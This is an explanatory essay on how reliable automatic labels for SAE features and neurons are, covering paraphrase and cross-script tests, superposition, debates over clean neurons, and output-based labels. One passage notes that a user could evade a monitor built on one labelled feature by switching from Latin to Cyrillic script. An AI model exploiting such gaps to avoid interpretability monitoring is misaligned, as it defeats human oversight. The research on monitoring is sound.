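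When a feature misses some of the inputs its label describes, there isn't always a second feature that covers them. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) repeated the first-letter test on other SAEs. The very sparse ones had no feature for a given letter. The best candidates were active on only 9% to 70% of the words starting with it, and no other feature made up for the rest.

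### The same meaning in other words

A label such as "political leaders" describes a meaning, so it implies that the feature will stay active when someone rewords the text. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested this with paraphrases on GPT-2, using TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number, $k$, of the strongest features.

Features active on at least half of all activations nearly always survived a paraphrase, which is unsurprising for features this common. Rarer features, active on 0.5% to 5% of activations, survived only 65% of the time in the smallest SAE and 59% of the time in a larger SAE with a higher $k$. Features as rare as the Star Wars one, which is active on 0.026% of activations, had too few cases to measure.

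To find the cause, the researchers varied the number of features and $k$ separately. Changing the number of features made almost no difference, but raising $k$ from 32 to 128 cut the survival rate of rare features from 64.5% to 49.7%, while reconstruction improved. With a larger $k$, more features sit close to the cutoff, where a slight change of wording can push them below competing features. Features nearest the cutoff disappeared in 94% of cases, compared with less than 1% for those furthest from it. Adding a training objective that kept features near the cutoff above competing ones raised the survival rate by about 9 percentage points.

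So a miss may be weak evidence about meaning, because the evidence for the feature can be almost as strong as before when another feature narrowly outscores it. It's unclear how general this is. Tian and colleagues found the opposite trend, with higher average sensitivity in SAEs that had more features active at once, but they tested newly written texts instead of paraphrases.

Some features are supposed to change with the wording. *PSF-Med* (2026) describes one in MedGemma 4B, a Google model that answers questions about medical images. Its activation was 312 on "Is cardiomegaly present?" and 23 on "Big heart?", which mean the same thing. Further tests indicated that the feature responds to formal clinical language. Its activation also changed sharply when a paraphrase flipped the model's answer between yes and no. "Formal medical questions" would be a good label for it, but an explainer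 given only formal examples could easily label it "heart conditions".

Other features hold up fairly well. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) selected features for five personality traits and then had a language model paraphrase all the texts, 500 pairs for each trait. It reports that the same features still distinguished the two sides of the pairs. The conscientiousness feature was active on 349 of the 500 texts that expressed the trait and 20 of the 500 that didn't. The openness feature was active on 208 and 113, so it was active more often on texts that expressed openness but missed more than half of them.

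### The same sentences in Serbian

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested labels from Neuronpedia using Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. A fixed rule converts one alphabet into the other without loss, which makes this a cleaner test than paraphrases, which always leave some doubt about whether the meaning has changed.

The study took 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian from FLORES+, a collection of professional translations. The sentences came from news, educational texts and travel guides. Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrased each one, and native speakers checked and corrected the paraphrases. They accepted 96% of the English paraphrases unchanged but only 71% of the Serbian ones, although most corrections changed three words or fewer. The study also paired each sentence with an unrelated one of similar length.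 Each sentence, its paraphrase and the unrelated sentence appeared in four versions (English, Russian, and Serbian in both scripts), making 3,600 texts.

Karne ran the texts through Gemma-3-27B and recorded which of 16,384 features were active at the final token of each. He first measured how much any two sets of active features overlapped, using the Jaccard index:

$$J = \frac{\text{features active on both texts}}{\text{features active on at least one of them}}$$

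The overlap between two texts is the number of features they share divided by the number that either one activates. If each text activates 20 features and they share 11, the overlap is 11 / 29, or 0.38. An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, which share only their meaning, had an average overlap of 0.39 across the model's layers, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. Many features therefore respond to meaning across languages, so a label that names a meaning can be right in principle.

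To test individual labels, Karne selected features in two steps. A feature first had to be active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence. A language model then read its label and kept the feature only if the label described a topic or meaning and not, say, a script or a word ending. The label implies that such a feature will also be active on the other versions of the sentence. These are the miss rates at the four layers for which Neuronpedia had labels:

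| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, features missed the Serbian sentences about four times as often as the English paraphrases. A feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic. A feature labelled "diseases and conditions" missed a sentence about infectious diseases only in Latin-script Serbian.

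The comparison between English and Serbian overstates the difference, and Karne says that the cross-language figures should be treated as upper bounds. Every feature entered the test because it was active on the test sentence in both English and Russian. The English paraphrase and the Russian original are rewordings of the texts used for selection, so they have an advantage over both Serbian versions. If a feature was active on the selection texts partly by chance, that activation is less likely to recur in Serbian than in a rewording.

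This doesn't affect the comparison between the two Serbian scripts, because Karne used neither for selection. Features missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin at layer 53 (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48), but there was no clear difference at layer 16. The language, wording and meaning are identical, so the script must somehow cause the difference at layer 53. One possible reason is that Cyrillic text breaks into more tokens, but the difference in token counts explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap between the two scripts' feature sets.

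The amount of training text is a more likely explanation. English accounts for 40% to 45% of pages in a large public web archive, Russian for 6% to 7%, and Serbian for less than 0.3%. Most Serbian online is in Latin script. The miss rates follow this order, but the study didn't test this explanation directly.

The pattern doesn't depend on which model wrote the labels. The main results use Claude Sonnet's labels, and Gemini's gave a script ratio of 1.36 at layer 53. The pattern also appeared in two smaller Gemma models. In the smallest, which has about a billion parameters, features in the deepest layer tested missed 49% of the Latin sentences and 58% of the Cyrillic ones. The 27B model's features did not fire on 77% to 96% of unrelated sentences, so the features were still useful even in Cyrillic.

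Karne inspected 60 misses by hand and judged whether the labelled concept was in the sentence at all. It was clearly there in 42% of them and at least partly there in 58%. In the rest, the feature's inactivity in Serbian was consistent with its label, and its activity in English and Russian was the error. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" was active on every version of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands except the Cyrillic one. Many of the misses in the table therefore reflect stray activations. The percentages are rough, because Karne judged the cases alone and knew the script of each. Still, the true miss rate, counting only sentences that fit the label, could differ considerably from the figures above.

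The same check supports the labels in one respect, since 92% described the feature's strongest examples at least partly.

Karne recorded activity only at the final token, so a feature that responded earlier in the sentence would count as silent. When a feature is silent, a related one, perhaps more general, may also be active instead, as feature 13256 is on "state". The study didn't look for such replacements, so it doesn't show that Gemma understands the Cyrillic sentences less well. But the results do show that if someone monitors the model through one labelled feature, a user could avoid detection just by switching alphabets.

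### Labels that state their range

Karne suggests that explainers could draw activating examples from several languages, or that directories could flag features that respond inconsistently to equivalent texts. A more modest step would be to note on each label what text it has been tested on. The label for the "sta" feature would then read "Words beginning with 'sta', except 'state', which activates feature 13256. Based on reading stored examples; not tested on new text."

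A fuller label for the Olympic feature might read as follows, with invented numbers:

A feature labeled "Olympic athletes" was active at the end of 46 of 50 English news sentences on this subject and 33 of 50 in Serbian Cyrillic. It was also active on 8 of 50 English sentences about other athletes. Of 50 random passages that activated the feature, 41 fit the label. The label was not tested on paraphrases, fiction or passages over 40 words.

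The first two figures give the miss rate in each language. The third comes from near misses, which show whether "Olympic" belongs in the label, and the fourth gives the stray rate. The label would also need to include the threshold above which the feature counts as active, since raising it turns some weak activations into misses.

Counts are more informative than percentages alone. If a feature is active on all 20 test sentences that fit its label, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level, because 0.86^20 is about 0.05. With 300 sentences and no misses, the limit falls to 1%. Both limits apply only to text like the text in the test. Whether a label also holds for an untested language or kind of deception depends on whether its terms support such inferences, a problem the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised about predicates in general.

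## Features that respond to more than one thing

One short label can't fit a unit that responds to two unrelated things. The standard example is neuron 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, which responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Suppose a collection of images contains 600 cat faces and 400 car fronts, and the neuron is active on exactly those 1,000 images. Four possible labels would have these error rates:

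| Label | Images that fit the label | Miss rate | Stray rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat faces | 600 | 0% | 40% |
| Car fronts | 400 | 0% | 60% |
| Animals and vehicles | 10,000 | 90% | 0% |
| Cat faces or car fronts | 1,000 | 0% | 0% |

The last label is accurate, but it is two labels joined by "or". Knowing that the neuron responds to cats doesn't help anyone predict that it responds to cars, or whether it also responds to teapots. Delphi's prompt would also discourage such a label, because it bans lists of interpretations.

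### How superposition works

Polysemanticity is an observation about what a unit responds to, and superposition is one possible explanation. According to this hypothesis, a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks can learn to do this. They trained networks to compress a list of concept strengths, $x$, into a shorter list, $h$, and then recover the original:

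$$h = Wx \qquad\qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

In the simplest case, a network stores two concepts, A and B, in a single number. Let $h$ be the strength of A minus the strength of B, with no offset. If only A is present, at strength 1, then $h$ is 1 and the network recovers A = 1 and B = 0, because ReLU turns the negative reading for B into zero. If only B is present, at strength 1, then $h$ is −1 and the network recovers A = 0 and B = 1 in the same way. If both are present at equal strength, they cancel out and the network recovers neither. The arrangement works well only if A and B rarely occur together.

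Five concepts can share two numbers in a similar way. Place their directions 72 degrees apart, like the points of a regular pentagon, and give each a length of 1.20 and an offset of −0.45. The network then recovers these strengths:

| Concepts present | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

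The network reproduces a single concept perfectly. When two neighbouring concepts are present, it reproduces both too strongly. When A and C are present, it outputs neither and instead outputs B, which is absent. Elhage and colleagues call these errors interference. If each concept independently occurs in 1% of inputs, two or more occur together in only 0.1% of inputs, so the errors have little effect overall. If each occurs in half of inputs, two or more occur together in 81%.

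When trained networks had only two numbers to represent five common concepts, they stored the two most important concepts and dropped the rest. As the concepts became rarer, the networks stored more of them by letting their directions overlap.

Superposition would explain why single neurons are hard to label. If the two numbers in the pentagon are neuron values, the first neuron has a value of 1.20 for A, 0.37 for B and E, and −0.97 for C and D. Someone studying that neuron alone would see no clear pattern, even though each concept has its own direction. An SAE with five features could in principle learn those five directions from many examples of $h$. Researchers turned from neurons to learned dictionaries in this hope, and Jermyn's blind scoring of features and neurons at Anthropic seemed to support it.

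Polysemantic neurons don't prove that a network uses superposition. A network with two concepts and two neurons could store the sum of the concepts' strengths in one neuron and the difference in the other. Both neurons would then respond to both concepts, even though the network has enough neurons to give each concept its own. Elhage and colleagues also warn that it's very unclear which of their findings carry over from toy models to real networks.

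### Polysemantic dictionary features

An SAE doesn't guarantee one meaning per feature either, because its loss doesn't measure meaning. If a model represents 100,000 concepts and the SAE has 16,384 features, some concepts must share a feature or go unrepresented. The sparsity term also rewards the SAE for merging concepts that occur together, as in feature absorption.

Paulo and colleagues found a feature for "buffer", "buff" and "Buffy", which is polysemantic if judged by meaning rather than spelling. Puri and colleagues found another polysemantic feature, whose label captured only its main concept.

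It is harder to say how common such features are. Intruder detection offers some evidence, because the intruder is harder to identify when a feature is polysemantic. Suppose a feature has two unrelated meanings that occur equally often. In half of all questions, one of the four activating passages will be the only one with its meaning. Both that passage and the intruder will then look odd, and the judge has to guess between them. One in seven features scored below 30% in Paulo and Belrose's test. Some of these may be polysemantic, but a feature with no pattern at all would also score badly.

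One remedy is to give a feature several labels. PRISM, a method from 2025, sorts a feature's activating examples into groups of similar texts and has a language model label each group. NeuronScope, from 2026, also separates a neuron's activity into groups, but then uses the neuron's activations to revise each label. For the "buffer" feature, such a method could return one label about things that separate or protect and another about the television character.

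More labels will always cover more of a feature's activity, so coverage alone can't show that the labels are right. If every example had its own label, the stray rate on those examples would be zero. A method that always makes five groups will split even a feature that is active only on "forever", and return five versions of the same label. PRISM therefore also measures how similar a feature's labels are to one another. A stricter test would check each label separately on new text that fits it.

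### The cat and car neuron reconsidered

Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the original examples of polysemantic neurons and later worked on OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argued that he and others had misread those examples.

Under the new interpretation, the cat and car neuron detects V shapes. The things that activate it include a fox's pointed face, flames, the front of a car and the jets of water from a fireboat, according to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on the essay. Round things, such as balls and wheels, push its activation below zero.

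The mistake may have come from the tools. Researchers used to study a vision neuron by having software generate an image that activated it as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training images included so many cats and dogs that the software tended to add whiskers and fur, whatever the neuron was detecting. Cammarata's team made the generated images activate the neuron more like real images do. They also looked at what made the neuron's activation most negative.

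"V shapes" is a better label than "cat faces or car fronts" because it leads people to expect the neuron to respond to flames and water jets. However, these examples provide little evidence about how often the neuron fails to respond to V shapes. A tester would also need to find out how many V shapes, such as open books or flocks of geese, don't activate it.

Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that first introduced superposition to the field. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a car signal that seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the signal there for later neurons to recover. He now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind. In his view, the "dog neurons" actually detect objects that face the camera and have symmetrical sides, as dogs and cars do in many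 photographs.

To test superposition more directly, his team cut one InceptionV1 layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All 10 neurons were interpretable, but they were broader than the original ones. For example, a single neuron for curves and rings replaced ten that each detected curves at a particular angle. If networks respond to a shortage of neurons by packing unrelated concepts into the same neuron, these 10 should have been hard to interpret.

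This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons doesn't always produce arbitrary mixtures. It is a weak test of superposition in general, because the toy models predict superposition for rare concepts, and this layer detects simple shapes, such as curves, that are common in photographs. When concepts are common, the models predict that a network with too few neurons will drop the less important ones. A similar test on a layer that represents thousands of rare concepts, such as names, would be more informative.

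In the same research, SAE features responded several times more broadly than the original neurons. That conflicts with the usual reason for training SAEs, but a broad feature isn't necessarily polysemantic. A feature for vehicles is broader than one for red sports cars but can still have a single meaning.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually extends its response from one thing to related things. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think them unrelated, but each step makes sense given the one before. The neuron is still hard to label, because someone who knew the first two steps couldn't confidently predict the third.

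### What the 90% counts

From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of its neuron poles do mainly one thing, though many of these also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% do two related things, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. In models like this one, the activation is the product of two numbers, so it can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata counts the two sides separately, so if the cat and car neuron responds to V shapes on one side and round shapes on the other, it has two poles that each respond to one kind of shape.

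Counting each pole separately makes neurons look cleaner. If 10% of poles lack a single main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, about 19% of neurons have at least one such pole. A high share of clean poles also can't rule out superposition. In the one-number network that stores A and B, A uses the positive pole and B uses the negative pole, so both poles would count as clean even though the network has put two unrelated concepts into one number. This matters little for labelling, because each pole can have its own label.

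The figures also depend on judgement. Cammarata says they vary with how weak an activation one includes and with what one regards as a single thing. In smaller samples that he examined more closely, about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations. He included a rough number because early reviewers of the essay felt lost without one, and he warns against relying on it too heavily.

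OpenAI's 2023 project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The rise from 1.7% to 90% reflects a newer model, better tools and a different question. The OpenAI researchers asked how well a label predicted a neuron's activations, while Cammarata asks whether the things that activate a pole belong together. They could belong together even if the pole's label predicts its activations poorly.

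### Goodfire's measurements

Goodfire published a more technical study in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. This model also has one shared expert that processes every token.

Tigges and colleagues first tested how many neurons the model needs at any one time. They set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each token, which raised the model's loss (its average prediction error) by only 2.9%.

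Next, they traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron's activation and which later ones used its output. They grouped the cases that worked in similar ways, called each group a mode, and counted the modes for each neuron. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. This method avoids some of the guesswork in judging whether two topics are related, although someone still has to decide how similar two cases must be to count as one mode.

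Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- A judge model read the description and predicted whether a passage would activate the neuron. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- The researchers replaced a neuron's activations with values predicted from its description. In the range of strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that it was possible to repair after removing the neuron.
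- They used the descriptions to write new passages. These activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because random text contains few near misses. A label can also score that high while leaving out a whole meaning. One neuron in the study responds mainly to Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. Suppose 95% of its strong activations concern Colorado and 5% tornadoes, and the label mentions only Colorado. A judge that applies the label perfectly will recognise 95% of the activating passages and reject all the random ones. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 97.5%.

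The 73% figure is a share of the loss that the best possible replacement for a neuron can recover. If removing the neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and the best possible replacement recovers 0.008 of that, a score of 73% means the description recovers about 0.006. This test is more demanding than detection because the description has to predict how strongly the neuron responds to each token.

The third result is strong evidence that the descriptions capture something real, since the agents could write text that produced extreme activations. But a passage written to fit a feature's main meaning would not reveal a second one.

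All these results favour strong activations. Tigges and colleagues report that neurons have most of their effect when their activation is in the top or bottom 3% of its range, and that the descriptions are also most precise there. Setting weak activations aside is reasonable if the aim is to explain most of what the model does. It is riskier for an auditor, because loss is averaged over a lot of text. A 2.9% rise in loss could combine a tiny effect on almost every input with a large effect on a few unusual ones. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to both Goodfire publications, raises a related concern about the choice of test prompts, since one purpose of interpretability is to explain behaviour that nobody expected.

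The researchers don't say that every neuron has one meaning. They describe some neurons as genuinely polysemantic.

Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it benefits if customers believe that models can be understood. That interest is a reason to want independent replication, but it doesn't clearly favour neurons over SAEs, because the company has presented two nearly opposite technical views as good news for interpretability. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a page for an earlier podcast with Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, promoted the company's "breakthrough results in resolving superposition through sparse autoencoders".

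### Replies, and the case for superposition

The most detailed reply so far, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), tests the claim that models need few neurons at a time. It measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to prevent the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed 21.5% of its neurons and the smallest 37.9%. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed about 286,000 on each token, compared with 14,000 for the smallest.

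The reply also questions how far Goodfire's result depends on the type of model. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched, and if its neurons are counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. The same check has not yet been done on Goodfire's model.

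None of this shows that the neurons are polysemantic, because a model could use 286,000 neurons on a token that each have one clear meaning, though a person would find it very hard to follow them all. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% estimate.

*We have strong evidence that interesting semantic features exist in superposition*, a forum comment, argues for superposition from the success of SAEs. It points out that methods assuming many rarely active concepts have found more interpretable directions than principal component analysis, a standard technique that looks for perpendicular directions of greatest variation. This is some evidence that models contain such concepts. The evidence would be stronger if SAEs failed on networks that have learned nothing, but Heap and colleagues got similar label scores from trained models and models with random weights.

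Another argument is that neurons share the connections between layers. The layers of a language model pass information through the residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. GPT-2 Small has 36,864 neurons, 3,072 in each of its 12 layers, and they all write to a stream of 768 numbers. At most 768 directions in that stream can be perpendicular to one another, so the neurons' outputs have to overlap.

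In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied a one-layer model at Anthropic and argue that even perfectly monosemantic features would have misleading connections, because the features communicate through a narrow channel. Anthropic's researchers had earlier found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku between features that were never active together across millions of tokens. Someone who read those connections as part of how the model works would be describing interactions that never happen. A feature's label can therefore be right even when a diagram of its effects on other features is wrong.

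In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons. She argues that the stream needs compression much more, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, so the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. She also cites a Goodfire method for breaking a model's weights into components, which found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026) add some support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

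If Linsefors is right, Cammarata could be correct about neurons, but people who study the residual stream would still need dictionaries, because the individual numbers in the stream have no special status. Many of the SAEs on Neuronpedia work on the residual stream, so labels for their features would be no more reliable than before. But the evidence for clean neurons weakens the case for training SAEs on neurons, as Anthropic did in 2023.

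### Counting the meanings of one neuron

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as one thing. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. One of his tools indicated that the neuron also had unrelated functions. On closer inspection, the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the tool had missed because it used only the preceding text.

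The neuron has a different number of meanings under each of these rules:

| What the count includes | Meanings | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Strong activations only | The Titanic | 1 |
| Weak activations, each topic separate | The Titanic; other voyages; steam-age technology | 3 |
| Weak activations, related topics together | Travel and technology in the age of steam | 1 |
| Each topic separate, and the next word | The three topics; "boat" comes next | 4 |

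A broad enough label can always describe everything a neuron responds to as one thing, but it will have more misses, meaning passages that fit the label but don't activate the neuron. Suppose a tester collects 100 passages about the Titanic, 100 about other voyages and 100 about steam-age technology, and the neuron is active on 95, 30 and 20 of them, respectively. The label "the Titanic" has a miss rate of 5%, but 50 of the 145 activating passages (34%) don't fit it. The label "travel and technology in the age of steam" fits all 145, but the neuron is inactive on 155 of the 300 passages, a miss rate of 52%.

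Counting only strong activations would change the result again. Perhaps 90 passages about the Titanic would remain and almost nothing else, so the narrow label would look nearly perfect. Two researchers could agree on all these measurements and still disagree about whether the neuron has one function or three. A label such as "the Titanic; more weakly, some other voyages and steam-age technology" would let them record the measurements without settling that question.

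## Whether a label names what the feature does

A label written from activating examples describes what turns a feature on, which may differ from what the feature does once it is active. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and competition but makes the model more likely to write about war.

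"Business competition" is an input-based label, which describes the text that activates the feature, while "war" is an output-based label, which describes the feature's effect. Together, they suggest that the feature promotes the idea of war in business and social settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war". Someone who monitors a model with this feature needs the input-based label, but someone who steers with only that label won't expect the output to shift toward war.

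### Labels written from a feature's effects

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested two cheap ways to write output-based labels. One of them, VocabProj, needs no text at all. It compares the feature's direction with the numbers that the model uses to score each possible next token:

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v)$$

Here $v$ is the feature's direction, LayerNorm rescales it, and each row of $W_U$ belongs to one token in the model's vocabulary. Suppose the rescaled direction is (2, 1) and the rows for "war", "market" and "peace" are (3, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, −2). The scores are then 7, 2 and −4, so the feature raises the score of "war" most and lowers that of "peace". An explainer reads the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens and writes a label.

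VocabProj ignores what later layers do with the feature, but the other method, TokenChange, takes it into account. The researchers run the model on 32 random passages, raise the feature's activation, and record which tokens' scores change most on average. The explainer then labels the feature from those tokens.

The researchers compared these labels with ordinary ones on several thousand features and neurons from four models. For the input test, a language model read a label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, which is similar to intervention scoring, the researchers steered the model with the feature and, separately, with two random features. A judge model then picked which of the three sets of text fitted the label, so guessing would succeed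 a third of the time.

Labels from activating examples scored higher than output-based labels on the input test and lower on the output test, with gaps as large as 15 to 30 percentage points. Labels that Transluce, a research organisation, had selected by simulation score did best on the input test but worse than output-based labels on the output test. This is to be expected, because simulation scores measure only how well a label predicts a feature's activity.

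Combining both kinds of evidence gave the best results overall. On Gemma-2, combined labels beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points on both tests. But both tests are fairly lenient. A label passes the input test even if the two averages barely differ. A rough label can also pass the output test, because two random features are unlikely to produce text on a similar subject.

Output-based labels can also help find text that activates a feature. In SAEs for Gemma-2, some features seemed dead because no text in the available corpus activated them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used output-based labels to find text that did.

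### Reading a feature from its weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, dispense with both the corpus and the explainer. They treat a feature as a pair of directions, one that the encoder uses to read the model's activation and one that the decoder uses to write to it, and compare each with the model's vocabulary:

$$\text{read scores} = w_{\text{enc}}\,W_E^{\top} \qquad\qquad \text{write scores} = \mathrm{FinalNorm}(w_{\text{dec}})\,W_U$$

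The model uses $W_E$ to turn each input token into a vector and $W_U$ to score possible next tokens. Tokens with high read scores tend to activate the feature, and the feature promotes next tokens with high write scores.

For some features in layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B, the label is almost obvious from the write scores. One feature's top tokens include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "coldest", and another's are forms of "your" in several languages. A third has "trusted", "distrust" and "mistrust" near the top of its list. It clearly has to do with trust, but the list doesn't show whether steering with it would make the model more or less trusting.

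Liu and Deng count a feature as semantic if its ten top tokens are similar in spelling and in how the model represents them, and if its scores are concentrated on few tokens. By the write scores, 24% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B are semantic. These shares depend on the cutoffs, which the researchers set at the median of one layer, but they changed with depth in much the same way under other cutoffs.

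In Llama-3.1-8B, many features in early layers have coherent read scores, but almost none have coherent write scores. By the last layer, more than half have coherent write scores. Input-based labels therefore suit many early features, and output-based labels suit many late ones.

To check that the write scores predict real effects, the researchers set semantic features to zero on the text that activates them most and measured the change in the score of the token each feature favours most. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, which changes the token's odds by a factor of about 2 to 1,200. Removing a comparable non-semantic feature changed the score by 0.02 to 0.13. These results confirm that later layers don't cancel the effect. They are weaker evidence about whether the effect matters in ordinary text, because the researchers chose both the prompt and the token to suit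 the feature.

Features without a coherent list of tokens may still do something specific. A feature can change which earlier words the next layer attends to, or make later words more likely to attend to its own position. A label for such a feature would have to describe a step in the computation, which activating examples seldom reveal.

A feature's direction may work for steering even when its encoder never turns the feature on. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) calls a feature read-inert if it stays off when its concept is present, and write-inert if forcing it on doesn't affect that concept. In five cases where two concepts pointed in opposite directions, the features were read-inert but steered strongly. Switching such a feature off has no effect because it is never on, so a researcher who ran only that test would wrongly conclude that its direction is useless.

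### A neuron that adds "John"

A unit can also seem to represent a different number of things depending on whether we look at the text that activates it or at its effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at Anthropic, describe neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It makes the token "John" more likely both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it asks for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatic label, written from the text that activates it, doesn't mention John.

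This neuron contributes the same thing when the topic is password cracking as when it is the New Testament, and the output-based label "John" explains why the two go together. Someone who looked only at the inputs would have good reason to call the neuron polysemantic, since the topics have nothing obvious in common. With the label, but not with the list of topics, one can also predict that the neuron might respond to other questions whose answer is John.

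The reading comes from the J-lens, a tool that estimates which words a direction inside the model makes more likely. According to Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, the lens measures how sensitive the model's later activity is to small changes at many positions in text, then averages the results. Some positions give very noisy measurements, so they have built a version that mostly discards the worst groups of measurements. Because the lens only estimates a neuron's effect, a direct test is still useful. Shone and Dunlap tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

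The label "John" is also incomplete because it doesn't specify when the neuron is active. An auditor who used the neuron to watch for password cracking would get false alarms from Bible study. The neuron also doesn't store the fact alone. Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represent related concepts.

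In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by both their inputs and their outputs, using activating passages, automatic labels and J-lens readings. The chosen neurons detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with them worked about as well as using trained methods. Because these tests used practical tasks with known answers, they are better evidence for the combined method than one striking neuron is.

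### Features that mark errors without causing them

A feature can be more active when a model is wrong and still play no part in the mistake. Patel, Chen and colleagues looked for such features in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (April 2026). They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, and measured uncertainty by how evenly a model spread its probability over the four answers.

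The researchers compared confident wrong answers with confident right ones. They called a feature a pure incorrectness feature if it was more active on the wrong answers and did not also distinguish uncertain right answers from confident right ones. They then set these features to zero, one at a time, at the last token of the prompt.

In Llama, 68% of the 137 features tested changed accuracy by almost nothing. The average change was −0.03 percentage points, or about two questions in 7,021. In Gemma, fewer than half of the features (42% of 195) produced no change, but the average change was even smaller, at −0.01 points.

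Part of the explanation may be that these features were poor markers of error to begin with. A classifier that used them to predict whether an answer was right did little better than chance. The researchers also ran thousands of statistical tests without correcting for their number, so some features may have qualified by luck. When they divided confident from uncertain answers at the median instead of using the extremes, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features stayed in the category. Most of the others marked uncertainty as well.

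Features that marked both error and uncertainty were more useful. Three of them, from one layer of Llama, predicted whether an answer was correct almost as well as the model's own output probabilities. When the researchers used them to decide which questions to skip, accuracy rose from 62% to 81% on the 53% of questions that remained. Suppressing 55 features of this kind raised accuracy on all questions by only 1.1 points, compared with 0.05 for random features.

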